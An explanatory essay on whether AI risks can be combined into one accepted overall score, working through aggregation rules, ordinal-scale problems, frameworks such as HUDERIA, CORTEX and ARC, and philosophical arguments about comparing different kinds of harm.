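# Can there be one accepted way to aggregate AI risks, and what does the lack of one mean for AI assurance?

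## What does it mean to aggregate AI risks, and who wants it done?

Aggregating AI risks means combining separate assessments of a system's risks into one overall assessment. Suppose an employer wants to buy software that ranks job applicants, and hires an assessor first. The assessor finds that the rankings are reliable from one run to the next and that the defences against tampering are good. But the software ranks older applicants somewhat lower than equally qualified younger ones, and an outsider could, with effort, recover some personal data from the model. The employer can't tell from these findings whether the software is acceptable until someone decides how much a fairness problem counts against good security.

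An aggregation scheme specifies in advance what the assessor counts, on what scale, with what weights and by what rule. Many such schemes exist, but Schmitz and colleagues surveyed them in 2024 and found none that was universally accepted.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk is the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference between a hazard and a risk with the ocean. It is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

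*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk in the same way. But the Act covers more kinds of harm, because *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to look for risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. If an applicant loses a job offer because software marked her down for her age, she has suffered no injury or property damage, so it is hard to say that any harm has occurred under the product-safety definition.

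Developers respond to risks with controls, such as filters, access limits or human review. The risk that remains is residual risk. A system's overall residual risk is all of its residual risks taken together. The AI Act requires each residual risk and the overall residual risk to be acceptable.

A risk dimension is one kind of risk that an assessor examines separately. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) proposes five dimensions that a tester could measure from a finished model and its data: performance, fairness, privacy, robustness to attack and explainability. A weight is a number that sets how much one dimension counts in the overall result relative to the others.

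AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence so that others can rely on claims about an AI system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from auditing. They say an audit looks at what a system produces, mostly after its release, while assurance also covers how people designed and built the system and continues through its life. But organisations within the UK mean different things by the same assurance term, and usage also differs between countries, according to *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, Thinks Strategy and Insight's research for the British government.

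### Combining within one risk, and combining several

People use "combining risk" to mean two different operations, which are easily confused. One combines a probability and a severity into a single risk. The other combines several risks, each already estimated, into an overall judgement.

Medical device makers keep the two operations separate. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* includes a typical chart for the first. The paper's author, Jos van Vroonhoven, convened the working group on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The chart has five levels of probability, from improbable to frequent, and four of severity, from minor to fatal. Each cell falls into a negligible zone, an unacceptable zone, or a middle zone where the maker should look for ways to reduce the risk further. One hazard can lead to several harms of different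 severity, and van Vroonhoven wants each rated as a separate risk. Rating only the worst harm could miss a milder one that is a higher risk because it happens more often.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies the method to AI. Her example hazard is a language model that completes text in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups. The hazard becomes a risk only once it has both a severity and a likelihood rating. She rates the severity as critical, a grade that includes discriminatory harm leading to physical or mental injury to several people, and the likelihood as occasional, meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten.

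Many findings about AI never get that far. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examines 21 metrics commonly used to judge the fairness of hiring tools and finds that only one can quantify probabilistic uncertainty. The age gap in the ranking software is incomplete in this way. It is a measured difference between two groups, and the assessor still has to estimate how often it will keep someone from getting a job and how bad that would be.

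In the medical device process, the maker combines risks after accepting each one individually. Van Vroonhoven explains that several small risks could add up to an unexpectedly big one. For example, if a device has twenty independent hazards, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a serious injury, the chance of at least one such injury in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A maker could reasonably accept each of the twenty risks but reject the total. If the hazards were not independent and a single fault set off all twenty, the yearly chance would fall back to 1%, but the injuries would happen together.

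That sum works only because all twenty hazards lead to the same kind of injury. Aggregating AI risks gets difficult when the harms differ in kind. For the ranking software, probability theory can give the chance that either a privacy leak or an unfair rejection occurs, but not how many unfair rejections are as bad as one leak.

Aggregation can be difficult even within a single dimension of risk, such as fairness. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 fairness metrics, which rest on different ideas of what fairness is and can contradict each other. An assessor who reports one fairness score has already combined some of these metrics, much as a teacher combines a term's assignments into a course grade. An overall risk score then combines the scores for each dimension, as a grade point average combines course grades.

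### Risk as a set of scenarios

Specialists have struggled even to agree on what risk is. Kaplan (1997) recalls in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it.

The definition that Kaplan had put forward with Garrick in 1981 starts from three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), made up of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

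*R* = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …, (*s*ₙ, *p*ₙ, *x*ₙ)}

Since no analyst can think of everything, Kaplan and Garrick add one more category, with its own probability, for the scenarios nobody has listed. The analyst can then order the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities from the worst down to get a risk curve, which gives the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage.

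The usual way to shrink this set to one number is to multiply each probability by its damage and add the products, which gives the expected damage. Engineers often express it in money, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives the unit as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick think the formula "probability times consequence" misleads people, because it equates an unlikely disaster with a frequent nuisance. Take two invented designs of the ranking software, where at most one of two things goes wrong in a year:

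| | Batch of wrong rejections (€20,000) | Leak of applicants' records (€1,000,000) | Expected damage per year | Chance of losing €20,000 or more | Chance of losing €1,000,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 50% | 1% | €20,000 | 51% | 1% |
| Design B | 10% | 1.8% | €20,000 | 11.8% | 1.8% |

The two designs have equal expected damage. But design A is far more likely to do some harm, while design B is nearly twice as likely to do great harm, so their risk curves cross. Kaplan and Garrick argue that when risk curves cross, nobody can readily call one risk bigger than the other.

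How much this matters depends on who is using the estimate. An insurer that covers thousands of similar systems can work with the expected figure, since good and bad years largely even out. An employer that buys one system and could be ruined by a single leak would want to see the curve.

Kaplan and Garrick allow for a more refined number. The analyst can convert each amount of damage into a utility, a figure for how bad it would be for the person deciding, and then take the average. A cautious employer could then count a €1,000,000 loss as more than fifty times as bad as a €20,000 loss. This makes any two risks comparable, "but only at the cost of a great loss of information". Someone who receives only the final figure cannot recover the scenarios or the attitude to loss that went into it, or tell how well the analyst knew the probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition gives each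 scenario a range of possible frequencies with a degree of confidence attached, so that one curve becomes a family of curves.

The table also prices wrong rejections and leaked records in euros, which fixes how bad one is relative to the other. Kaplan and Garrick don't require this. When there are several types of damage, they treat damage as a vector, a list with one entry per type. With two types, the curve becomes a surface that gives the chance of exceeding both a given level of the first and a given level of the second. Even a single scenario can involve several types of damage. Kaplan's later example is a fire with a likelihood of 0.01% that costs $100,000, injures two people, pollutes the surroundings and embarrasses the company.

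### What people want an overall figure for

Developers need some overall view of risk when reducing one risk raises another. ISO/IEC tell drafters of standards to take care that a measure against one risk does not create another that is intolerable. In the hiring case, the developer could record applicants' ethnicity to test for unequal treatment, but a leak would then expose more about them. Suppose this lowers the fairness risk from 4 to 2 on some scale and raises the privacy risk from 1 to 2. With equal weights, the weighted sum falls by one point, so the developer should record ethnicity. If privacy counts three times as much as fairness, the sum rises by one point and the developer should not.

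However, the developer may not need the sum. Kaplan and Garrick suggest comparing the curves for two designs and asking whether the better one is worth its extra cost. One person choosing between two versions of a system can do this with private weights, or without writing any down, and nobody else has to agree with their choice of weights.

A verdict that outsiders can compare is much more demanding. Kim and colleagues concede that one-off assessments may find the same faults as a standard process, but argue that such assessments can't provide consistent expectations and comparability across systems. A buyer with reports from two assessors needs the same score to mean the same thing in both. Many assessors now write such reports. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about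 £1.01 billion in 2024. It also acknowledges that it is unclear what standards these companies and the systems they assess should meet.

The people asking for a verdict on AI risks don't all want the same information from it. Piorkowski and colleagues contrast a regulator, who wants to know whether a model meets the legal criteria, with the model's business owner, who wants to know what the results mean for revenue. The researchers still expect overall scores to be popular, as they are in schools and product reviews. They worry that the caveats will get lost, as margins of error do when newspapers report polls.

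Readers can also mistake a statement about evidence for one about risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, grades audits by level of assurance, meaning how confident the auditor is in the conclusions. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Kaplan and Garrick would object to a verdict based on risk alone. They write, "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" They argue that a rational person takes a risk only for its benefits, and refuses it if a safer option offers the same benefits. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk more loosely, as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. On either view, the acceptable level depends on facts outside the system, so two assessors could agree on every risk in the ranking software and still disagree about whether an employer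 should use it.

### Three meanings of "universally accepted"

The phrase could mean at least three things, and they ask for very different amounts of agreement.

- **One formula.** Every assessor scores the same dimensions and applies the same fixed weights to every AI system. Any two systems would then be directly comparable, a chatbot with a braking system.
- **One procedure.** Everyone follows the same steps, but each domain, such as medicine or recruitment, sets its own weights. Scores would be comparable within a domain and not necessarily between domains.
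- **Translation.** Different schemes stay in use, and a known rule converts a result under one into a result under another, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Piorkowski and colleagues point out that different risks matter for different systems, which is a reason to doubt the single formula. For example, fairness between people is irrelevant to a model that predicts manufacturing defects, and attackers are less of a threat to a model behind a company firewall. Ignoring such differences makes a formula's scores misleading, but adjusting for them makes the scores harder to compare. They regard this as an open problem, which other fields share. Setting weights by domain only partly solves it, because the risks that matter can still differ between two systems in the same domain.

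Translation fails if the schemes discard different information, though it looks the least demanding option because nobody has to give up a scheme. For example, one scheme might report a system's worst (highest) score across four dimensions, and another the average. A system with scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 and a system with four scores of 2 both average 2, but their worst scores are 5 and 2, so no rule can derive the worst score from the average. If the assessors also publish the four separate scores, anyone can work out both results.

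## How do existing frameworks combine risks, and do their results agree?

Suppose the employer is now choosing between two hiring tools. An assessor has scored both from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk) on four risk dimensions:

| | Reliability | Fairness | Privacy | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Tool A does well on every dimension except fairness, where it gets the worst possible score. Tool B is mediocre on all four. Any sensible aggregation rule would rank a tool first if it were at least as good as the other on every dimension. Neither tool is, because A is better on three dimensions and B is better on fairness, so their ranking depends on the rule.

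### The main rules

The simplest rule is to average the scores. Tool A gets (2 + 5 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.75 and Tool B gets 3.25, so A looks less risky. Averaging treats one point as equally important on every dimension and lets good scores offset bad ones. An applicant whom Tool A unfairly turns down might not agree that its privacy protection offsets the unfairness.

A weighted sum drops the first assumption but keeps the second. The assessor multiplies each score *s* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

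*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1

If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the tools tie when fairness has 40% of the weight. So two assessors who agree on all eight scores will still recommend different tools if one gives fairness 35% and the other gives it 45%.

Under the maximum rule, a system's overall risk is its worst score. Tool A gets a 5 and Tool B a 4, so B is rated less risky. Low scores can't offset a high one, which suits a cautious assessor. But the lower scores have no effect on the result, so a tool with four 5s would tie with Tool A. The result also depends on how many dimensions the scheme has, because adding one can raise the maximum but never lower it. If every system had a 10% chance of a top score on each dimension, independently, 34% of systems would get at least one top score in a scheme with four dimensions,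 and 72% in a scheme with twelve.

Some frameworks add up points for risk and subtract points for controls. Tool A starts with 11 points and Tool B with 13. If Tool B's developer earns three points for controls, its total drops to 10 and it ranks as less risky than Tool A. This ranking makes sense if the controls reduce the risks that the assessor counted. But unless the scheme ties each deduction to a particular risk, the developer could earn all three points for keeping better records.

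Multiplying the scores gives 40 for Tool A and 108 for Tool B, so A again ranks as safer. Multiplication works for expected damage, but across dimensions it needs scales with a meaningful zero. If the scale started at 0, one harmless dimension would make the whole product 0, however bad the others were. The result also depends on whether the scores measure risk or safety. Suppose the assessor scores safety instead, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), by subtracting each risk score from 5. Tool A's safety scores are 3, 0, 3 and 3, with a product of 0. Tool B's are 2, 2, 2 and 1, with a product of 8. B now ranks as safer, although the assessor's opinions haven't changed.

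Finally, hybrid schemes can reject a tool for one bad score even if its total is good. For example, a scheme could reject any tool with a 5 and rank the rest by their averages. It would reject Tool A, so the employer would buy Tool B. If A's fairness score had been 4, A would have passed with an average of 2.5 and ranked above B. The employer's choice therefore depends on whether the assessor scores the fairness problem as a 4 or a 5.

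### Why ordinal scores cannot safely be averaged

The assessor's scores are ordinal, meaning that a 5 is worse than a 4 by an unspecified amount. The assessor could equally label the top grade 10 instead of 5, since this keeps every score in the same order. Tool A's average would then rise to (2 + 10 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 4, while Tool B's would stay at 3.25. This would reverse the ranking without any change in the tools or the evidence.

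| Rule | Tool A | Tool B | Less risky | Less risky if the top grade is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.75 | 3.25 | A | B |
| Weighted sum, fairness 50% | 3.5 | 3.17 | B | B |
| Maximum | 5 | 4 | B | B |
| Product | 40 | 108 | A | A |
| Reject any top score, then average | Rejected | 3.25 | B | B |

The tipping point for the average is 7. If the top grade is worth less than 7, A wins, and if it is worth more, B wins. Put differently, the employer should prefer A only if going from a 4 to a 5 is less than three times as bad as going from a 3 to a 4. That is a reasonable question to ask about a fairness problem, but an assessor who averages the scores never asks it. Whoever numbered the grades from 1 to 5 has already answered it, probably without meaning to. (The product reverses as well if the top grade is worth 14.)

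The maximum rule is less sensitive to relabelling, because relabelling every dimension in the same way never changes which score is highest. But it still requires grades on different dimensions to be comparable. The rule ranks Tool B ahead only if a 5 on fairness is worse than a 4 on transparency. If experts decided that a 5 on fairness was only as bad as a 3 on transparency, Tool A's worst score would be 3 and it would rank ahead.

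A similar problem affects risk matrices, the charts of probability against severity that many assessors use to grade individual risks. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that such a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix divides probability at 50% and damage at €50,000. A risk with a 45% chance of €45,000 in damage falls in the lowest cell. A risk with a 55% chance of €10,000 in damage lands one cell higher because its probability is above 50%. Yet the expected damage is €20,250 for the first and €5,500 for the second.

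Cox also points out that very different risks can share a cell. In the same matrix, a 5% chance of losing €1,000 gets the same grade as the €20,250 risk. The errors are worst when severe harms are rare and frequent ones are mild, which is common. Cox found that in such cases a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

Scores can still be useful. An assessor can try several spacings of the grades and check whether the ranking stays the same. A tool with scores of 1, 2, 1 and 1 would rank better than Tool B under all of them. But the ranking of close cases like A and B can change with the spacing, and these are the cases where a buyer most needs help.

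### What twelve frameworks do

In a 2024 survey, Schmitz and colleagues identified twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes that give at least some direction on risk aggregation. They looked for frameworks from countries with at least five AI laws or policies in an OECD database, and searched the websites of EU institutions and earlier reviews. They left out purely academic proposals and company publications.

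They compared four characteristics that shape the overall result:

- what the framework means by risk, and how much of it the framework tolerates
- whether the application affects how the risks combine
- whether the framework puts numbers on individual risks
- how detailed its instructions for aggregation are

The frameworks differed a lot on the first point. Most treated risk as purely negative, and only the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST counted possible benefits as part of risk. Frameworks that aim to minimise risk were about as common as those that encourage accepting some risk for the sake of benefits.

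Half of the frameworks included a method for assigning numbers to at least some risks. Most of these methods attached points to verbal grades such as "moderate", so the ordinal problem applies to them. Only a few used countable quantities, such as the number of people affected.

Far fewer frameworks explained how to combine the numbers. Schmitz and colleagues found three quantitative rules. Germany's Data Ethics Commission and Britain's Alan Turing Institute take the maximum. A German model called VCIO takes averages. Canada's government adds some sets of scores and subtracts others. None of the three rules adjusts its weights to suit the application.

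The frameworks with only general guidance tell assessors to take the application into account, but they don't say how. So no framework in this sample offers a calculation that is both repeatable and fitted to the application. Schmitz and colleagues think a single fixed scheme can't suit every application. In their example, a sticker might provide enough transparency for a car charger that uses AI to estimate charging time, while a system that helps doctors classify strokes from scans needs detailed documentation of its limits. They suggest setting weights separately for each domain.

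Schmitz and colleagues compared the texts of the twelve frameworks but didn't apply all twelve to the same system. Their survey therefore shows that the rules differ, but not how often the frameworks would reach different verdicts.

### Canada, VCIO and HUDERIA

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for federal departments that want to automate administrative decisions. Each answer carries points. For instance, an official who expects the decisions to have little to no impact on people's rights or freedoms adds one point, and one who expects a moderate impact adds two. The total is the raw impact score. Another set of questions, about measures such as consultation and data checks, produces a mitigation score. The tool then calculates:

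- current score = raw score × 0.85, if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum
- current score = raw score, if the mitigation score is lower

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum score, places the project in one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. A department that earns 79% of the mitigation points gets no credit for them.

The two hiring tools illustrate the effect of this deduction, if we treat their scores as questionnaire answers. Tool A has 11 of 20 possible points, or 55%, and Tool B has 65%, so both are at Level III. If both developers earn the deduction, Tool B drops to about 55% and stays at Level III, while Tool A drops to about 47% and moves to Level II. Tool A's fairness score is still 5, and the measures that earned the deduction need not relate to fairness.

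The Canadian questionnaire includes questions about context, but the points for context are just added to the total. A sensitive setting therefore raises the risk score of every project in it by the same amount, but doesn't make a fairness problem count for more than a transparency problem.

The VCIO model is named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Values are broad aims such as fairness. Each value has criteria, and each criterion has indicators. For each indicator, the assessor picks the observable (a description of what the developer has done) that fits best, and each observable has a fixed score. Averaging these scores up through the levels gives a score for each value. Two assessors who pick the same observables must reach the same result, which is an advantage over frameworks that leave aggregation to judgement.

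However, the layout of such a tree can act as a hidden set of weights, because each indicator counts for less when its criterion is split into more of them. Suppose fairness has two criteria, one with a single indicator and one with four. If each level is a plain average of the level below, the single indicator makes up half of the fairness score and each of the other four makes up an eighth. Schmitz and colleagues also note that the model doesn't require the assessor to specify the application. This may be why its developers describe it as a measure of compliance with values and don't claim that it measures a system's risk.

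HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its numerical version comes from a proposal that the Alan Turing Institute prepared for the Council. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, give each possible harm a risk index:

risk index = gravity (1 to 4) + people affected (0.5 to 2) + likelihood (1 to 4)

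The framework adds scores to get an index for each harm, and the highest index among all the harms sets the general recommendation for the system. An index of up to 5 is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. In the framework's sample report, discrimination gets 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, which is moderate, and a threat to life or to physical or psychological integrity gets 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, which is high.

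Leslie and colleagues add scores, although risk is usually calculated as probability times severity, because they regard their categories as roughly logarithmic. If each step on a scale stands for a tenfold increase, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. The scale for the number of people affected fits this pattern, since its boundaries are 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 and each step adds half a point. This scoring also implies that one step up in gravity counts as much as affecting about a hundred times as many people.

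The argument works less well for likelihood, which has four grades: unlikely, possible, likely and very likely. If "very likely" meant 90% and each grade were ten times the one below, "likely" would mean only 9%. The gravity grades are described only in words, so nobody can check how far apart they are.

Leslie and colleagues say they tested and calibrated the bands with criticisms of risk matrices, including Cox's, in mind. They treat the index as a preliminary guide to how much further work a project needs, and expect stakeholders to revisit the ratings later. However, one of their examples doesn't fit the formula. They describe a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people as high risk, but the formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

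The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted the *HUDERIA* methodology in November 2024. Assessors using it consider scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood. It is not legally binding, and governments may adapt it or use all or part of it. Two governments could both follow HUDERIA and still combine these variables by different rules.

### Newer schemes: AURA, CORTEX and ARC

The survey did not cover academic proposals, and several have appeared since. Their arithmetic is more explicit than that of most of the twelve frameworks, so its effects are easier to see.

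*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores individual actions by AI agents. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 on each dimension in each relevant context, such as an untrusted website. AURA takes a weighted average across contexts within each dimension, then a weighted sum across dimensions, and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. In the sample settings, an agent may proceed with an action that scores under 30, needs safeguards for one between 30 and 60, and must refer anything higher to a human.

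This is a weighted sum, so a good total can hide a bad score. AURA therefore also reports how concentrated the risk is, based on the variance of the scores. If the employer converts the hiring tools' scores to AURA's scale (1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1) and weights all four dimensions equally, Tool A gets 44 and Tool B gets 56, both in the middle band. But the concentration figure is 65 out of 100 for A and 22 for B, so a reader can tell that A has a serious problem somewhere. For a low score with high variance, Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers. The conversion still assumes equal steps between the grades, so the ordinal problem remains.

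Satta Chiris and Mishra put every result on the same 0–100 scale so that people can compare tasks and systems. Such comparisons are hard to justify when users can change so much of the scoring. One suggested split gives 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to dimensions for the field and 10% to dimensions for the particular action, and a language model can propose some of the dimensions as it goes. Two scores of 44 might therefore rest on different dimensions. In the paper's one sample case, an agent signs a user up for a website. The action scores 58, so the agent stops to confirm the user's email address and identity. Satta Chiris and Mishra don't report any data on whether actions with higher scores do more harm.

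Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, score 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, such as leaks of personal data or discriminatory outcomes. Their default formula is:

score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

*U* combines the vulnerability's likelihood and impact. The other terms are context sensitivity (*C*), governance level (*G*), technical exposure (*T*), how widely people can reach the system (*E*) and residual risk (*R*). All of them run from 0 to 1. A score below 0.30 is rated minimal, and 0.85 or above is rated critical.

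Likelihood and impact together carry only 35% of the weight, which produces strange results. For a general-purpose chatbot, the other five terms add up to about 0.438, so two vulnerability groups with a likelihood of 0 still score 0.438, which counts as low rather than minimal. Discriminatory outcomes have the highest possible likelihood and impact but score only 0.770, so no vulnerability in that chatbot could be rated critical. With the paper's default values for recruitment software, possible scores run from 0.53 to 0.86, so a failure with zero likelihood would be rated a moderate risk. If the terms were multiplied instead, that failure would score zero.

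*U* has a problem of its own. Muhammad and colleagues want combinations of high likelihood and high impact to escalate disproportionately, and use this formula:

*U* = 1 − e^(−3*x*), where *x* is likelihood times impact, divided by its maximum of 25

This curve flattens at the top, so it does the opposite. *U* rises by 0.45 when likelihood times impact goes from 0 to 5, but by 0.04 when it goes from 20 to 25.

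Muhammad and colleagues tested the scheme with a simulation that varied the inputs slightly at random, 1,000 times for each of ten vulnerability groups. The typical scores hardly moved. For discriminatory outcomes, the median was 0.769, against an original score of 0.770. But the simulation kept the weights fixed, and another assessor is most likely to dispute the weights. It also didn't compare the scores with any outside measure of harm.

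CORTEX would give the two hiring tools nearly the same score. It bases likelihood on how often a type of failure appears in a public database of AI incidents, so both tools get the same likelihood figure for discrimination. Tool A's poor fairness result could affect its score mainly through *T* and *R*, which together carry a quarter of the weight.

The most recent of the three schemes is from July 2026. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and the sensitivity of the data. The tiers work like this:

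- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is fully autonomous.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **Low:** every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5.

ARC is a maximum rule with an extra check on autonomy. Liu and colleagues describe it as a combination of a maximum and an average, with the average separating medium from low, but the average never changes the tier. If the average is 1.5 or more, some dimension must score at least 2, which already makes the agent at least medium.

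Taking the maximum of twelve dimensions tends to produce high ratings. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score as illustrations, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is medium, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. An agent that advises human decision-makers has an average score of just 1.42, but it is high risk because it may handle regulated data. The profiles are invented, and the paper doesn't test the tiers against real incidents.

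Liu and colleagues defend the strictness, arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property and that early warnings help developers build safeguards in time. They acknowledge the objection that strict tiers could discourage useful products, and mention the voice technology that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. The strength of this objection depends on which controls the top tier triggers. In ARC, these include outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval. If most agents fall in that tier, an organisation has to spend the same effort on all of them or find another way to set priorities.

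None of ARC's twelve dimensions measures fairness. If the two hiring tools use the same data and have the same powers, they get the same tier even if their fairness scores differ. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because ARC is meant for deciding how much control an agent needs, not which product to buy. But an employer who took "same tier" to mean "same risk" would miss the one serious problem the assessor found.

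## Can different kinds of harm be measured on one scale?

The maximum rule and the average both assume that an assessor can compare grades for different kinds of harm. People often object that such harms have no common measure. This could mean that no common unit exists, that it would be wrong to trade one harm against another, or merely that people haven't agreed on a unit. Negotiation or a vote might settle the lack of agreement, but not the other two problems.

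### Ranking without a common unit

Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, which people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no single unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable if no comparison holds between them, such as one being better or the two being equally good. Things that share a unit can always be compared, and so can some things that don't. Chang's example is justice and mercy. No unit measures both, yet a state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for its political legitimacy than a parking officer's merciful decision not to write a ticket.

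Some AI harms can be compared even though they are of different kinds. Most people would agree that publishing every applicant's medical records is worse than giving one group slightly less convenient interview times. They can judge this without deciding whether privacy matters more than fairness in general. Chang argues that even when two values are incomparable in the abstract, a striking instance of one is plausibly comparable with a trivial instance of the other.

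In her view, two things can be compared only in a particular respect. A leak might be worse than a biased ranking in how many people it affects, but less bad in how it affects their careers. So an assessor who calls one system riskier "overall" has to explain what "overall" covers, such as harm to applicants or the employer's legal exposure.

Close cases are harder. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls this the small improvement argument. The same argument applies to the hiring tools. Suppose the employer can't say which tool is less risky, and Tool A's developer then improves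 its privacy a little. If the employer still can't say which is less risky, the tools weren't equal to begin with.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain these cases. Raz thinks the options have no ranking (confusingly, he calls this incommensurability). Others blame the vagueness of words like "better", or our lack of information. Chang thinks the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. An assessor needn't settle this dispute, but such cases are awkward for any scheme that gives each system a single score. One number is always greater than, less than or equal to another, so the scheme ranks the two tools even if nobody can defend the ranking. A scheme that allowed the verdict "neither is less risky" would represent close cases more accurately, but would be less helpful to a buyer.

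### Money, healthy years and severity grades

In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) accept that money, the obvious candidate for a common unit, works for some rights, such as the right to property and the right to conduct a business, but they call it alien to others, such as freedom of expression, and to principles like democracy. They also cite the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, which concluded that the effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. If an applicant loses a job offer because of her age, an assessor can estimate her lost pay, but the discrimination would still be wrong if she found a better-paid job the next day.

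Health economists use a different unit, the healthy year. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health counts as less. Suppose a medical chatbot's bad advice causes one patient to die ten healthy years early and leaves 200 others at 95% of full health for a year. Each harm is a loss of ten healthy years, so the unit puts death and mild illness on one scale. It also covers mental illness, but the rejected applicant has lost healthy years only if the rejection made her ill.

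A severity scale with grades such as low, medium, high and very high can cover any harm that an assessor can describe. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, prefers such scales for harms to rights. He points out that nothing can measure a credit-scoring system's discrimination as exactly as a sensor measures temperature.

| Harm | Money | Healthy years | Severity scale |
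|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | Treatment costs and lost earnings | Well covered | A grade |
| Unfair rejection for a job | Lost pay, but not the discrimination | Only any illness that follows | A grade |
| Leak of personal data | Fraud losses, but not the loss of control | Only any illness that follows | A grade |
| Manipulation of an election | Very little | Almost nothing | A grade, if assessors can agree on a benchmark |

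The severity scale covers the widest range of harms because it needs the least information, but it doesn't establish how the grades for different harms compare. The wording of the grades can also introduce mistakes. Mantelero criticises the numerical version of HUDERIA for pairing each level of gravity with a fixed duration, so that a catastrophic harm is always irreversible and a serious one never is. He also objects to its fixed bands for the number of people affected. If a health system discriminates against all 5,000 people with a rare disease, the harm falls in the lowest band even though it affects the whole group.

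Researchers could try to extend one of the narrower units by asking people how much money, or how many healthy years, they would give up to avoid discrimination or a leak. The answers would supply a unit of sorts, so a common scale may be possible. But Raz's example suggests that many people have no exact exchange rate to report. Even if they did, it's not clear that an assessor could apply it to someone who never agreed to it.

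### The objection from rights

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) make the most direct case against a common scale in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, written about the draft AI Act. They argue that fundamental rights and societal values are often "hardly comparable, nor are they commensurable". They offer several reasons, which don't all support the same conclusion.

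One objection to a single scale is that a number can leave out part of a harm. Measures such as differential privacy treat privacy as anonymity or secrecy, but the right to data protection also covers people's freedom to develop their personality and to act without fear of what others will do with their data. Choosing one metric means choosing one idea of privacy, and assessors may then ignore whatever the metric doesn't capture. Rights also depend on each other. For example, data protection helps to prevent discrimination, so an assessor can't neatly separate the two harms before adding them up. These are good reasons to distrust the available measures, but they don't prove that a better one is impossible.

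Another reason is that a sliding scale makes it look as if a system may violate a right up to a point. Many fairness metrics, for example, compare error rates between groups, and a system could pass such a test while still discriminating against some of the people it assesses. Orwat and colleagues see rights as boundaries that a state or company may cross only in narrowly defined circumstances, so for them a low risk score doesn't excuse a violation. Their objection is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if the measurement were perfect.

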